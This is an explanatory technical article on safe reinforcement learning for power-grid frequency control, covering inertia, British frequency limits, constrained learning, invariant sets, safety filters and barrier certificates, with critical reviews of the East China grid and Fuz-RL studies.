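# Safe reinforcement learning for frequency regulation in power grids with high renewable penetration

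## Grid frequency, its limits and what a learning controller does

Safe reinforcement learning for frequency regulation is a branch of control engineering in which researchers train software controllers by trial and error, usually in simulation, and try to prove that the trained controllers will keep an electricity grid within its operating limits. Frequency is the number of cycles the grid's alternating current completes each second, which is 50 in Europe and much of Asia and 60 in North America. For most of the history of electric power, mechanical governors on steam and water turbines have held it steady. Batteries, solar plants and wind plants are now taking over part of the turbines' work. They feed the grid through power-electronic devices called inverters. Software can change an inverter's output in a fraction of a second, and reinforcement learning is one way to decide what that software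 should do.

### Why an imbalance moves frequency

The rotors of conventional generators on one grid all turn in step. In *Inertia and the Power Grid*, Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) compare them to machines linked by chains, with electromagnetic forces acting as the chains. When a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power. The remaining generators make up the difference from the kinetic energy of their rotors, which slow down. The rotors' speed sets the grid's frequency, so the frequency falls. A surplus of generation speeds them up. Bigger mismatches between supply and demand cause bigger and faster changes in frequency, according to the *Frequency Risk and Control Policy* (2020) of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British transmission grid.

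The swing equation puts this into one line:

M dω/dt = −Dω + u + d

- ω is the frequency deviation, in hertz: the measured frequency minus its nominal value.
- t is time in seconds, so dω/dt is the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF).
- M is the inertia, here the power imbalance in gigawatts that moves frequency by one hertz per second.
- D is the damping, the power relief for each hertz of deviation. It arises because many motors draw less power when the grid slows; some papers add the turbines' own automatic response.
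- u is the power that the controller adds (or withdraws, if negative).
- d is the disturbance, every uncontrolled change in generation minus every change in demand. An outage makes d negative.

Papers differ in the signs they give u and d, with no effect on the physics.

This is the one-area form, which treats a whole grid as a single rotating mass. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) gives the fuller version, which has one such equation for each bus, or node, of the network, plus a term for the power flowing along each line. In a network without losses, the power that leaves one end of a line arrives at the other, so the flows cancel when the equations are added. If all buses also have the same frequency, the sum is the one-area equation, with M and D as totals. This form cannot show one region swinging against another, but operators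 still rely on it. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) describes a single-bus model of this kind, which the British control room uses for day-ahead planning and in real time. The model closely reproduced the frequency recorded during a large disturbance on 14 March 2025.

Suppose an outage of fixed size d occurs and no controller acts. The solution is then

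ω(t) = (d/D)(1 − e^(−Dt/M))

Frequency starts to fall at the rate d/M and levels off at d/D, so inertia sets how fast it falls but not where it settles. Operators measure inertia as stored energy E, in gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA·s), and M equals 2E divided by the nominal frequency. On Britain's 50 Hz grid, 90 GVA·s gives an M of 3.6 GW per hertz per second, and losing 1.8 GW makes frequency fall at 0.5 Hz per second. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) uses this case and adds 12 GVA·s for the inertia lost with the failed unit, which gives a minimum of 102 GVA·s before the fault.

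### One outage from start to finish

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, divides the aftermath of an outage into periods in *Primary Frequency Control* (2023). The first runs from the outage to the nadir, the lowest frequency reached. Inertia acts immediately and automatically. Primary control begins when frequency leaves the deadband, a narrow range around nominal in which governors do not respond. Frequency stops falling only when the extra generation and the reduced demand together equal the power lost, and inertia determines how much time there is to reach that balance.

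Frequency then rebounds until about 20 seconds after the loss, and between 20 and 60 seconds it levels out below nominal. Proportional control makes this offset unavoidable. If primary control follows the rule u = −kω, where k is its strength in gigawatts per hertz, the steady state of the swing equation is ω = d/(D + k), which is zero only if the disturbance is zero. Secondary control removes the offset by having a central computer send new power targets every two to six seconds. Frequency returns to nominal in 5 to 15 minutes, sometimes longer. Tertiary control then rebuilds the reserves. Primary response must last throughout. NERC shows a simulated case in which some plants withdraw their response early and frequency starts to fall again before secondary control takes effect.

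A loss of inertia deepens the nadir less when primary control is faster. NESO reran the disturbance of 22 December 2023 in simulation with 102 GVA·s of inertia instead of the actual 172 GVA·s. The nadir was only 0.026 Hz lower, at 49.27 Hz. This is one simulated event, but it suggests that fast response can replace a good deal of inertia.

Britain has several levels of frequency limits, listed below. The normal range comes from *Industry data and reports*, a page by National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor.

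| Frequency | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 49.8 to 50.2 Hz | Normal operating range |
| 49.5 to 50.5 Hz | Statutory range; after a large loss, frequency must be back at 49.5 Hz within one minute |
| 49.2 Hz | Floor for the loss of any single generating or importing unit |
| 48.8 Hz | Relays begin to disconnect customers |

According to Denholm and colleagues, utilities in most of the United States start disconnecting customers when the frequency falls to 59.5 Hz, and those in Texas at 59.3 Hz. Both limits are about one per cent below the nominal 60 Hz.

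In May 2026 Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a cut in minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GVA·s, with at least ten weeks at an intermediate trial level first (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026). Ofgem had refused approval in December 2025 and asked for better evidence. The annual risk report behind the decision was introduced because of the August 2019 blackout, and an independent reviewer wanted it to include lessons from the 2025 Iberian grid collapse as well. NESO expects the lower inertia to save £96 million a year. It is also buying another 200 MW of fast response, which it estimates will reduce the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23 years.

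The floor of 49.2 Hz therefore holds only under certain conditions. The British security standard lists "secured events" and requires the operator to run the grid so that none of them would push frequency past its limit (Ofgem, 2026). The list does not include several large losses at the same moment. NESO estimated that covering them all would cost about £20 million a year and judged that the market could not yet supply the necessary response. Mathematical guarantees for learned controllers likewise hold only for a stated range of disturbances.

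### What renewables change

Wind and solar power affect frequency in three ways. Their output varies with the weather, which adds to d. They displace spinning generators, which lowers M. Their headroom, the extra power they could still deliver, also depends on the weather. A solar plant that already produces all it can is able to reduce its output when frequency is high but cannot raise it when frequency is low. Its owner can create headroom by running the plant below its available maximum, but this loses energy, and a passing cloud may remove the headroom. Similarly, a nearly empty battery can absorb power but has little to deliver.

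Lower inertia does not necessarily make a grid less reliable. Denholm and colleagues argue that inverter-based resources reduce a grid's inertia but also respond faster, which reduces how much inertia the grid needs. Their example is Texas, where wind supplied a record 58% of power at one moment in 2019. The grid stayed reliable, partly because some large customers had agreed to cut their demand within moments of a fall in frequency.

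Inverters are more flexible than governors as well as faster. In the classic governor, weights spin on a shaft. When the shaft slows, they move inward and a lever opens the steam valve further. The response is proportional to the deviation, a rule engineers call droop. In an inverter, a program reads the frequency and calculates a power target, using almost any formula that respects the device's power limits. The formula could, for example, give a gentle reaction to small deviations and a steep one to large ones. Yet Tabas and Zhang (2021) observed in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* that inverters still mostly imitated the governor's proportional rule, largely because good nonlinear rules are hard to design by hand.

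Cui and colleagues score a controller by the largest frequency deviation at each bus plus a weighted average of the squared control power. Under such a score, nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones. Finding a better rule means searching over all possible functions, so researchers use neural networks to represent the rule and reinforcement learning to train it.

### How reinforcement learning works here

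Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy by trying many. A policy π maps the state x to an action u and is usually a neural network. The state describes the grid at a given moment, for example by the frequency deviation and rotor angle of every generator. The action is the power that each controllable inverter injects. A cost c(x, u) scores each moment, typically by adding up frequency deviation and control effort. Much of the literature instead maximizes a reward, which is the negative of this cost.

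Since learning algorithms mostly work in discrete steps and frequency moves continuously, researchers first cut time into short intervals, as Chen, Qu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*, describe. With a step of τ seconds the swing equation becomes

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + (τ/M)(−Dωₜ + uₜ + dₜ)

One training episode starts from some state, applies a disturbance such as a lost power plant, and lets the policy act for a number of steps while the computer records the cost. After each batch of episodes the algorithm shifts the weights of the network in the direction that lowers

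J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ)]

Here E is the average over starting states and disturbances, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. Early in training the policy tries more or less random actions, which could be disastrous on a real grid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training therefore takes place in simulators, which leaves a gap between the simulated grid and the real one. Chen and colleagues add that many standard methods assume the rules leading from one state to the next stay the same over time, but on a grid these rules change.

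Nothing in J(π) forbids a dangerous frequency. The most common remedy is a soft penalty, an extra cost for each violation. A more formal one is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the framework just described, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action; the constrained version adds a second cost g, which measures violations, and a ceiling b:

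minimize J(π) subject to E[Σ γᵗ g(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ b

The ceiling applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still enter unsafe states, which Yu and colleagues call a "fatal flaw" for safety-critical uses. Suppose g equals 1 when an outage drives frequency below 49.2 Hz and 0 otherwise, and b is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a policy that fails in one outage out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) therefore singles out a stricter, state-wise version, in which the violation cost must stay below its ceiling at every step. Most limits in power systems are state-wise, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024). An average is suitable only where briefly exceeding the limit does no harm, as with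 the load on some lines.

### Low cost, stability and respect for limits

Three properties of a controller are easy to confuse, and a paper that proves one of them may leave the others open.

A controller with low expected cost performs well on average over the disturbances in training. This does not guarantee stability, which requires the grid to settle at an equilibrium after a disturbance. Cui and colleagues warn that a learned controller can produce reasonable-looking trajectories in training and still destabilize the system in testing, because training covers a limited number of samples and stability has to hold over a whole region of states. Penalizing large deviations, however heavily, does not guarantee stability across that region.

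Constraint satisfaction means that frequency never crosses the limit, and a stable grid can fail at this. For example, a grid with D = 0.5 GW per hertz and a droop controller with k = 1.5 GW per hertz is stable, but after a loss of 1.8 GW its frequency settles 1.8/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.9 Hz below nominal, at 49.1 Hz, and stays below the British lower limit until secondary control acts. Conversely, a frequency that wanders between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz forever never settles but breaks no limit.

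Whether a controller is safe can depend on which limit is meant, even when the limits apply to the same quantity. When NESO simulated the March 2025 disturbance with less inertia and a starting frequency of 49.85 Hz instead of the actual 50.12 Hz, frequency stayed above 49.2 Hz but had difficulty returning to 49.5 Hz within the minute.

### Invariant sets, safety filters and barrier functions

The strongest guarantees come from an older branch of control theory that reasons about sets of states. Its usual starting point is a linear model of the grid,

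xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + E dₜ

where the matrices A, B and E say how the present state, the control action and the disturbance each affect the next state.

The **disturbance set** W contains every disturbance that the guarantee covers. For a single disturbance it is simply an interval:

W = {d : |d| ≤ dₘₐₓ}

The disturbance can take any value in W at each step, including the worst one every time. Tabas and Zhang estimate W conservatively from the capacity of the uncontrolled loads and renewable plants. They also note that one can enlarge W with fictitious disturbances that represent model errors.

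**Forward invariance** is the property that a system which starts inside a set S never leaves it:

if x₀ ∈ S, then xₜ ∈ S for every t ≥ 0

A **robust controlled-invariant set** is a set that some allowed control can make forward invariant against all of W. With U for the actions within the inverters' power limits, the condition is:

for every x ∈ S there is a u ∈ U such that Ax + Bu + Ed ∈ S for every d ∈ W

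The controller has to choose u before it knows d, so one action must work against all the disturbances. Such a set is often smaller than the set of states the operator finds acceptable, because from some acceptable states near the edge, no available action can prevent a violation.

In the one-area model one can work this out by hand. Let S be the band |ω| ≤ s, and let the inverters add or withdraw at most uₘₐₓ. For ordinary, short time steps the band is robustly controlled-invariant when two conditions hold:

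uₘₐₓ + Ds ≥ dₘₐₓ and τ ≤ Ms/dₘₐₓ

The left-hand condition requires headroom plus the damping at the edge of the band to cover the worst disturbance. For s = 0.8 Hz, which corresponds to the floor of 49.2 Hz, a loss of 1.8 GW and an assumed damping of 0.5 GW per hertz, the inverters need 1.4 GW of headroom. The right-hand condition limits the time between control decisions. With M = 3.6, the controller must decide at least every 1.6 seconds, and halving the inertia halves that interval. Both conditions assume inverters that measure perfectly and respond instantly, so a real grid would need more headroom and more frequent decisions. The frequency guarantee holds only while the headroom is available. If clouds reduce it below 1.4 GW, no policy the neural network has learned can keep the band invariant.

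The **safe action set** collects the actions that are permissible in the present state:

Ω(x) = {u ∈ U : Ax + Bu + Ed ∈ S for every d ∈ W}

A policy that always picks from Ω(x) keeps the next state in S, where Ω is again non-empty, so it can stay in S at every later step. In the example above, with decisions every tenth of a second and 1.4 GW of inverters, every action is safe against a low frequency until the grid falls to about 49.28 Hz, so a learned policy can choose freely over most of the range. Below 49.28 Hz fewer actions are safe, and at 49.2 Hz only full power is.

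A **safety filter** makes sure that the choice does fall inside the set. It takes the action u′ that the network proposes and, in its most common form, returns the nearest safe one:

u* = the u in Ω(x) that minimizes ‖u − u′‖

Yu and colleagues call this action projection, and in their survey it is the most popular way of handling constraints in power systems. It requires solving an optimization problem at every time step, which Tabas and Zhang avoid by using a closed-form formula called the gauge map. With either method, every policy behind the filter is safe for every disturbance in W, so safety does not depend on which disturbances the training episodes sample. The episodes only need to sample them well enough for good performance.

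A **control barrier function** reaches a similar end by a different description of the safe set. It is a function h that is non-negative exactly where the state is safe, and each action has to satisfy

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ), with 0 < η ≤ 1

The margin h may shrink by at most the fraction η in one step, so if it starts at or above zero it never becomes negative. Suppose h is the distance of frequency above 49.2 Hz and η = 0.25. At 49.6 Hz the margin is 0.4 Hz, so frequency may fall no lower than 49.5 Hz in the next step. With a small η, the controller must slow a fall in frequency well before it reaches the limit. With η = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe, much as the safe action set does.

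Sometimes no action meets the condition, for instance when the inverters have run out of headroom. Many designs therefore add a slack variable ε ≥ 0, subtract it from the right-hand side and penalize it heavily; Yu and colleagues mention a penalty weight of 10¹². The optimization then has a solution whenever the power limits allow any action at all. This is sensible engineering, but whenever ε is above zero, the barrier condition has failed and the proof of invariance no longer applies.

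Su and colleagues count barrier functions among the methods that encourage safe behaviour without assuring it, whereas Yu and colleagues present control barrier functions as a tool for hard constraints. The difference depends largely on whether the function is added to the training objective, where it is a soft penalty, or imposed as a condition on every action, which makes it a constraint. Even then, the constraint is only as reliable as its prediction of xₜ₊₁, which comes from a grid model and a measurement of the grid's state that both contain errors.

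### The test systems

Researchers mostly test these methods on small standard networks, whereas real interconnections contain hundreds or thousands of generators. The IEEE 9-bus system has nine buses, three generators and three loads, which is small enough that an invariant set can still be computed. Tabas and Zhang use a modified version with controllable inverters. The IEEE 39-bus system is a simplified model of the New England transmission grid with ten generators, one of which represents all the neighbouring grids. It is large enough for regions to swing against each other.

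## Controllers that learn the limits from penalties and data

The proofs behind invariant sets and safety filters need a model of the grid, and a good model is getting harder to build because renewables complicate the grid's dynamics. Meanwhile, control centres receive more and more real-time data. In *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025) see both trends as a reason to move towards model-free controllers, which learn from trial runs alone. Engineers still have to supply a simulator, but the learning algorithm only runs it and does not analyse its equations. The simulator can therefore be far larger and less linear than any model for which engineers can compute an invariant set.

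Training can also address many objectives at once. An operator wants balanced power, lines within their ratings, low costs and as little load shedding as possible. Each of these can be a reward term or a constraint, whatever its mathematical form, so even a count of overloaded lines can be used.

Another argument is that worst-case caution sacrifices performance. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on a toy system with only position and velocity. The set that stayed invariant under the worst disturbances covered 23.6% of the permitted states and excluded the controller from 41.7% of the high-reward regions. The paper's own method, which learns how cautious to be, achieved 2.17 times the return of the worst-case method, with a safety rate of 97%. Whether the other 3% is acceptable depends on whether the limit tolerates brief violations.

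### Penalties that adjust their own weight

With an ordinary soft penalty, the designer has to guess its weight. If the weight is too low, the policy breaks the limit whenever that pays, and if it is too high, the policy neglects everything else. The Lagrangian method finds the weight during training. Let G(π) = E[Σ γᵗ g(xₜ, uₜ)] be the expected violation cost of the constrained decision process and b its ceiling. The method combines the two costs into one:

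L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(G(π) − b)

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of a unit of violation. Training alternates between two steps. It changes the policy so as to lower L at the current price, and then it updates the price with a step size σ:

λ ← max(0, λ + σ(G(π) − b))

The penalty weight rises while violations exceed the ceiling b and falls when they are below it. If training converges, the policy meets the ceiling. The designer only has to choose b, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

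During training, the policy must break limits before the penalty weight λ rises. The method also has the same weakness as the constrained decision process, because G is an average. In practice, even this average may exceed its ceiling. For example, Wan and colleagues start λ at 0.001 in their benchmark tasks and cap it at 0.2, so violations no longer raise λ once it reaches the cap.

One can instead make the penalty steeper near the limit. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) adds a barrier function to the reward of a controller that sheds load to restore voltage on the 39-bus system. The penalty grows without bound as the voltage approaches its limit. A policy that minimized this cost exactly would stay inside the limit, but training on a finite number of episodes only approximates the minimum. Researchers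 who build safety filters often use policies without a filter as their baseline. Tabas and Zhang did this with a soft penalty on the 9-bus system, and others did it on a model of the British grid.

### Line limits on the East China grid

The largest study of this kind covers the East China grid, which has 4,463 buses, 5,686 lines and 579 generators. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) was written by engineers from the grid's operator and a software company. When the grid loses a large power source, its five provincial control areas share the missing power in preset proportions based on their spinning reserves. This restores frequency but often overloads the lines between areas, and dispatchers then need several rounds of correction. The learned controller is meant to divide the missing power so that the balance is restored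 in one step without overloading the lines. It handles secondary and tertiary control and leaves the existing primary control in place.

The agent observes the voltage at every bus, the flow on every line, the output of every generator and the total power imbalance. It can change generator outputs and, in an emergency, shed load. The violation cost g is the number of lines above their limit at each step, and the ceiling is

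b = c̄ (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

where T is the number of steps in an episode and c̄ is the tolerated number of overloaded lines per step. Zhou and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so b approaches 100c̄ in a long episode. They do not give c̄. If it were 0.02, the ceiling would be close to 2, and a policy that overloaded one line for one step in every episode would satisfy the constraint. The count also treats a line 1% above its limit like one 50% above it.

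The reward is negative while any of the 49 monitored tie-lines and flowgates (groups of lines with a joint limit) is over its limit, and it then depends on the squared excess and the power imbalance. Otherwise, the reward is a positive constant minus a term for generation cost or network losses. As printed, the formula omits the imbalance once all the lines are within limits, and Zhou and colleagues do not explain what then makes the agent balance the grid.

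The soft actor-critic algorithm trains the policy. One neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and others, the critics, estimate the long-run reward. A bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero.

Zhou and colleagues started with operating records from May to August 2021. They varied the loads at random between 90% and 110% of their recorded values and simulated the partial or complete shutdown of two direct-current lines that feed the region. This gave 120,000 snapshots of the grid, 100,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. They list the power-flow software in the operator's control system and three commercial packages as possible simulators but do not say which one they used.

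Five agents that differed only in their random seed all covered the power imbalance in each of the 20,000 test cases. Two also left no line overloaded, while the others left overloads in 68, 86 and 16 cases, for success rates of 99.57% to 99.92%. A decision took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The benchmark, in which all generators respond in proportion to their reserves, overloaded between one and three lines in every case. The agents also reduced network losses by 1.8% to 3.1% compared with the benchmark.

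These are good results for line flows on a grid of this size. However, the benchmark failed in every case, which suggests that the test set contains only difficult cases, so the comparison does not show how often the proportional rule fails in ordinary operation. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that their method offers "guaranteed satisfaction of system operational constraints", but their agents left lines overloaded in 170 cases. Even a perfect score does not guarantee this, because zero failures in 20,000 independent cases gives only 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/20,000, or 0.015%, for cases drawn in the same way. The test cases come from the same four months and the same kinds of disturbance as the training cases, so this bound does not extend to a winter grid or a changed network. Zhou and colleagues leave changes in the network's layout to future work.

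The study gives even less information about frequency. Each case is a static snapshot, so it has no nadir or RoCoF, and the agent's state does not include inertia. Solving a case means that generation again matches demand. An agent could therefore score 100% even if the grid's frequency had already fallen far enough to disconnect customers.

The experiments used data from the real grid, but no agent controlled it. *Coordinated Active Power-Frequency Control Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later journal article by the same group and one more author, still presents the method as a way to help dispatchers make decisions. According to Su and colleagues, the few examples of training in real environments come mainly from low-risk settings such as building energy management.

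Zhou and colleagues recommend training several agents, keeping the best, and having several of them propose decisions that the operator compares or validates before carrying them out. Secondary control sends new targets only every few seconds, and a decision takes 20 milliseconds, so there is time for this check. But the safety of the final action would then depend on both training and the check.

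### A frequency test with noise, delay and changing inertia

Wan and colleagues test the penalty approach on frequency itself, under less ideal conditions. They point out that ordinary Lagrangian training estimates the future cost of a state as if measurements and dynamics were exact. Their method, Fuz-RL, instead adds random noise of increasing strength to each state, usually at 10 or 15 levels, and estimates the future reward and violation cost at every level. It sorts the estimates and combines them with a Choquet integral, a weighted average whose weights can depend on the ranking, so bad outcomes can count for more. A small neural network learns the weights.

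Wan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to planning for the worst grid model in a given set. The constraint still applies only to an expected cost. The method as they describe it also doesn't match the theorem. The network passes its weights through a softmax, so they add up to 1. The equation for the interaction between noise levels then has zero as its only solution, which reduces the Choquet integral to an ordinary weighted average with no built-in pessimism. In the proof, they mention a sigmoid instead, so the code may differ from the description. If it does not, any improvement comes from averaging over noisy states rather than from worst-case planning.

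The frequency test uses the 39-bus system. The controller adjusts generators' power targets and can shed load, but it does not control batteries or other inverter-based resources. Its task is to keep frequency between 59.8 and 60.2 Hz while load and renewable output fluctuate, to avoid loading lines above 120% of their capacity, and to keep control costs low. Wan and colleagues test three disturbances separately: random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz in the frequency measurements, a 100-millisecond delay combined with a 5% bias in the control signals, and a drift of up to 10% in the generators' inertia and damping. They add their method, Fuz-RL, to PPO-Lagrangian, a standard learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, and compare the result with PPO-Lagrangian alone.

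| Condition | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, Fuz-RL | Risk, PPO-Lagrangian | Risk, Fuz-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | −5,456 | −4,822 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Delay and bias | −6,358 | −5,789 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Drift in inertia and damping | −7,472 | −7,363 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The return is the total reward of an episode, and values closer to zero are better. Wan and colleagues define the risk as the proportion of constraint violations, so a risk of 0.14 probably means the controller broke a limit in 14% of the time steps. The risk is not the probability of a blackout, and it does not distinguish frequency violations from overloaded lines, or a deviation of 0.21 Hz from one of 2 Hz.

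Fuz-RL does better in every row, but its lowest risk is still 13%. With drifting inertia and damping, it breaks a limit almost half the time, and its return is only 1.5% better than the baseline's. A drift of 10% is small for a real grid. Britain's new minimum inertia of 102 GVA·s is 41% below the 172 GVA·s of 22 December 2023. There are no results for undisturbed conditions, so one cannot tell how much of the risk the disturbances cause. The frequency results also have no error bars, so a difference as small as 0.03 is hard to judge.

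The measurement noise has a standard deviation of half the distance from 60 Hz to the edge of the band, so about one reading in 22 would fall outside the band even if the grid stayed at exactly 60 Hz. If the test counts violations from the noisy readings instead of the true frequency, some of the counted violations are not real.

### A barrier that is itself a neural network

When a policy is trained with penalties, the only evidence that it is safe comes from test runs. Barrier-certificated reinforcement learning is meant to provide more evidence by training a second neural network along with the policy. Zhao and colleagues brought the idea to power systems in *A Barrier-Certificated Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enhancing Power System Transient Stability* (2023). Transient stability is the ability of generators to stay in step after a large fault, and it is closely related to frequency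 control. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) cites this work alongside several learned frequency controllers.

A barrier certificate assesses a policy that is already fixed, whereas a control barrier function helps to choose the action. Let f be the rule that takes the grid from one state to the next under that policy. According to the definition in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), a function h is a certificate if

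h(f(x)) ≥ 0 for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0

The states with h(x) ≥ 0 then form a forward-invariant set. If this set contains the starting state and no unsafe states, the grid never enters an unsafe state.

Finding such a function by hand is difficult for a large grid, so a neural network learns it from data. *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* describes the usual approach of collecting state transitions while the policy runs and minimizing violations of the barrier conditions on them. A typical training loss adds a penalty whenever h is negative at a starting state, h is positive at an unsafe state, or a recorded transition takes h from a non-negative value to a negative one. When the loss reaches zero, the network satisfies the conditions on all the samples.

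This shows that, from each sampled state and under the disturbance that occurred there, the policy stayed inside the set for one step. If 10,000 independent transitions that were not used in training show no violation, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of transitions from the same source violate the condition. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, so a 0.03% violation rate would mean about 260 violations a day. Not every violation would push frequency past its limit, since the learned set may leave some margin, but once the state is outside the set, the certificate no longer guarantees anything about what follows.

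The definition requires the condition to hold at every state in the set, and a robust version requires it for every disturbance in W, but samples cannot cover all of these states or disturbances. Samples are also likely to be scarcest near the limit, where they matter most, because a well-trained policy seldom goes there. If the policy or the grid changes, different states occur and the statistical statement no longer holds. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists a similar open problem: whether Lyapunov functions, the related certificates for stability, remain valid when a neural network approximates them and the data shift.

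Samples can support a proof if one knows how fast the functions involved can change. Suppose h(f(x)) changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, and is at least δ at a sample. Then it cannot be negative within a distance of δ/K of that sample, and enough samples with overlapping neighbourhoods would cover the whole set. But even a simple model of the 39-bus system would need too many samples. It has ten generator frequencies and ten rotor angles, and taking ten values for each gives 10²⁰ combinations. Checking a billion of these a second would take about 3,000 years, even without considering disturbances.

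Formal verification avoids this enumeration by checking whole regions of states at once. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, alternate between training a controller and verifying its neural barrier until they have a proof, and demonstrate this on systems with up to 12 dimensions. For more complex systems, Mandal (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, finds neural certificates hard to learn and even harder to verify, and proposes assembling them from smaller ones. Both approaches need an explicit f, so a full proof requires the grid model that model-free training was meant to avoid.

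## A closed-form safety filter built on an invariant set

Model-free training relies on test runs to check that a controller is safe. Tabas and Zhang instead assume a linear grid model with bounded disturbances and use it to compute an invariant set before training starts. A neural network then chooses only among actions that keep the grid inside that set. Their paper came out in 2021 and appeared at the American Control Conference in 2022. Its main novelty is the gauge map, a closed-form formula that replaces projection.

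### Invariant sets before neural networks

Engineers had already used invariant sets for frequency control, but for simpler decisions. *Set Theory-Based Safety Supervisory Control for Wind Turbines*, by Zhang, Raoufat and colleagues, is about when a turbine should start releasing some of its rotor's energy after an outage. A turbine that reacts to every small fluctuation loses energy and suffers wear, but one that reacts too late cannot keep frequency above the limit. Zhang and colleagues computed a "region of safety", which contains the states from which the turbine can still prevent a violation under every disturbance in a given range. A polynomial equals zero on the region's edge, and the turbine starts its support just before the grid crosses that edge. They found the polynomial with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of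 squares.

The filter was tested on the 39-bus system, with wind supplying more than half of the power, by removing a 400 MW plant. One wind plant started its support after a delay of about a second. The grid's average frequency bottomed out very close to the 59 Hz limit, which suggests that the invariant set was not overly conservative.

The calculation was intractable for a model with several generators, so Zhang and colleagues represented the grid's frequency by a single average. As a result, individual generators could briefly fall below 59 Hz. The region also shrank as inertia fell. In their lowest-inertia case, the turbine had about 0.2 seconds to react, and support started too late when it relied on regions computed for higher inertia, so they propose recomputing the region whenever the mix of running plants changes.

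### From a grid model to an invariant set

Tabas and Zhang describe each generator by two numbers, its frequency deviation ωᵢ and its rotor angle δᵢ, which measures how far the rotor has moved from its normal position. Differences between rotor angles drive power along the lines, and generators fall out of step if the differences grow too large. With ωᵢ in radians per second, the equations for generator i are

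dδᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = −Dᵢωᵢ − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(δᵢ − δⱼ) + uᵢ + dᵢ

Here cᵢⱼ is the strength of the electrical connection between generators i and j, and uᵢ and dᵢ are the shares of inverter power and disturbances that reach generator i. Dividing time into short steps turns this into the linear form xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Edₜ.

Three sets complete the model: X for the acceptable states, U for the inverters' power limits and W for the disturbances. Each is a polytope, a set described by a finite list of linear inequalities.

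The next step is to find an invariant set S together with a simple controller that proves it is invariant. The controller is linear, u = Kx, where K is a matrix of fixed gains. The pair has to meet three conditions:

- (A + BK)x + Ed lies in S for every x in S and every d in W, so the controller keeps the grid in S.
- S lies inside X, so every state in S is acceptable.
- Kx lies in U for every x in S, so the controller never asks for more power than the inverters have.

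Many pairs qualify, and Tabas and Zhang want the one with the largest S, since it allows the grid to operate in the most states. They restrict S to the form −s̄ ≤ Vx ≤ s̄, with a matrix V and a vector s̄, and use an existing algorithm that relaxes the search into a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices that standard software solves reliably. The program maximizes the volume of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside S, so the result is only approximately the largest set. The search is also limited to sets in which a linear controller can keep the grid's state, and a nonlinear controller might be able to keep it within a larger set.

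A grid with a single frequency shows the steps in numbers. Let x be the frequency deviation in hertz, let u and d be in gigawatts, and let the next state be

x′ = 0.98x + 0.02(u + d), with |x| ≤ 0.5, |u| ≤ 3 and |d| ≤ 3

With steps of 0.05 seconds, this corresponds to an inertia M of 2.5 GW per hertz per second and a damping of 1 GW per hertz. We can choose S to be the whole band |x| ≤ 0.5 and K = −5.5. At the upper edge, the controller withdraws 2.75 GW, which is within the 3 GW power limit. The worst disturbance adds 3 GW, so the next state is 0.49 + 0.02(−2.75 + 3) = 0.495 Hz, which is still inside the band. Any K between −6 and −5 would work. A weaker gain would let the worst disturbance push frequency out of the band, and a stronger one would exceed the power limit.

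### Safe actions as a list of inequalities

Kx is chosen to maximize the size of S, so its actions may be expensive or abrupt. It serves mainly to prove that safe actions exist. The neural network searches for better actions and may use any in the safe action set Ω(x).

Let vᵢ be a row of V and s̄ᵢ the corresponding limit. The next state satisfies the upper limit for every disturbance if

vᵢ(Ax + Bu) ≤ s̄ᵢ − max vᵢEd, with the maximum over all d in W

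The lower limit works the same way. The maximum depends on neither x nor u, so it can be computed once, before the controller goes into service. After the controller has measured x, the constraints are a list of linear inequalities in u, so Ω(x) is also a polytope.

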